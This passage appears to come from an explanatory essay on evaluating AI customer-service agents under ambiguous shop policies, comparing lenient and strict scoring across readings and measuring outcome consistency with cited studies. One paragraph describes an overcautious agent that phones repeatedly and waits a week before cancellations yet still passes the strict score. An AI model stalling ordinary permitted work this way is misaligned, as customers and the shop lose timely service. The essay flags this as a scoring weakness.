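The two scores point to different fixes. The two runs that fail on every reading are the agent's mistakes, and they would still be mistakes if the shop clarified the disputed points. Five runs pass on some readings and fail on others. Before blaming the agent for those, the shop has to decide whether expensive orders need a phone call or a longer wait.

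Both scores depend on the list of readings, so the shop should fix the list before anyone sees the runs and publish it with the results. Adding a very undemanding reading raises the lenient score, and adding a very demanding one lowers the strict score. If only one quantity is in dispute, the list needs only the two ends of the acceptable range. Suppose supervisors would accept any minimum wait between 6 and 48 hours. A run then counts towards the lenient score if the agent waited at least 6 hours, and towards the strict score if it waited at least 48. The strict score applies the supervaluationist test for truth, which requires a statement to hold wherever one draws the line within the acceptable range. The ends of the range are themselves vague, so the shop should check whether moving them slightly changes the result.

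Sometimes no outcome is correct on every reading of a policy. Suppose a customer is owed a full refund only if her kettle is unused, and she has boiled it once. Whether the agent grants or refuses the full refund, it is wrong on one reading of "unused", so its strict score for that task is 0. A low strict score on such tasks is therefore not evidence against the agent.

The strict score also rewards caution. An agent that phoned five times and waited a week before every cancellation would pass on all three readings of "reasonable effort", even though the shop would be holding the goods during the wait. The shop should report the average wait and the number of transfers to a person next to the scores, or include a reading that sets an upper limit on the wait.

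### Scoring consistency separately

Accepting several answers may seem to excuse random decisions. If a full refund and a refusal are both defensible for the kettle, an agent that chooses between them by coin toss gets a lenient score of 100%. Two customers with the same kettle who got different decisions would have reason to complain, even though both decisions are defensible under the policy.

The objection is correct about the lenient score, but a single-answer key handles the problem badly too. It would give the coin-tossing agent 50%, the same as an agent that is right about one kind of kettle every time and wrong about another every time. It is better to measure consistency on its own. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, do this for 15 models. If p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed, their outcome consistency for that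 task is

C = (2p − 1)²,

which is 1 when the agent always succeeds or always fails and 0 when it succeeds half the time. They then average C over all the tasks.

This formula needs to change when the score is lenient, because the coin-tossing agent passes every time. That gives p = 1 and C = 1, which would make the agent perfectly consistent. The shop should instead calculate the agreement rate from the outcomes themselves. For five refunds and five refusals, that rate is only 44%.

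For the ten runs about the $900 order, the match rate depends on which differences count. The agent did five different things, and only 7 of the 45 pairs of runs match exactly, or 16%. After six hours, the agent had cancelled the order in six runs and not in the other four, so if the shop compares only whether the customer still had her order by then, 15 + 6 = 21 pairs match, or 47%. The 47% figure is more useful for a customer who wants to know how long she has to pay, while the 16% figure would help a manager who wants to know whether the agent follows a stable procedure.

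Removing faulty tasks does not seem to make agents consistent. When Rabanser and colleagues compared the full set of airline tasks with the 26 sound ones, accuracy was clearly higher on the sound tasks but consistency was not reliably higher, so bad answer keys do not fully explain the agents' variation. High consistency is also not a sign of quality. Of the 13 agents that Princeton HAL lists for the 26 tasks, the least accurate, at 32.1%, has the second-highest outcome consistency because it often fails the same tasks every time.

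An agent can also read a clause differently from one run to the next even when every outcome looks acceptable. In one of the cancel-and-rebook tasks, Cao found that GPT-5 told the customer in one attempt that it could not cancel her booking under the policy's conditions. In another attempt, it said that the same conditions applied only to cancelling for a refund. To catch this, the shop can record which reading each run relied on and calculate the agreement rate for readings as well as outcomes.
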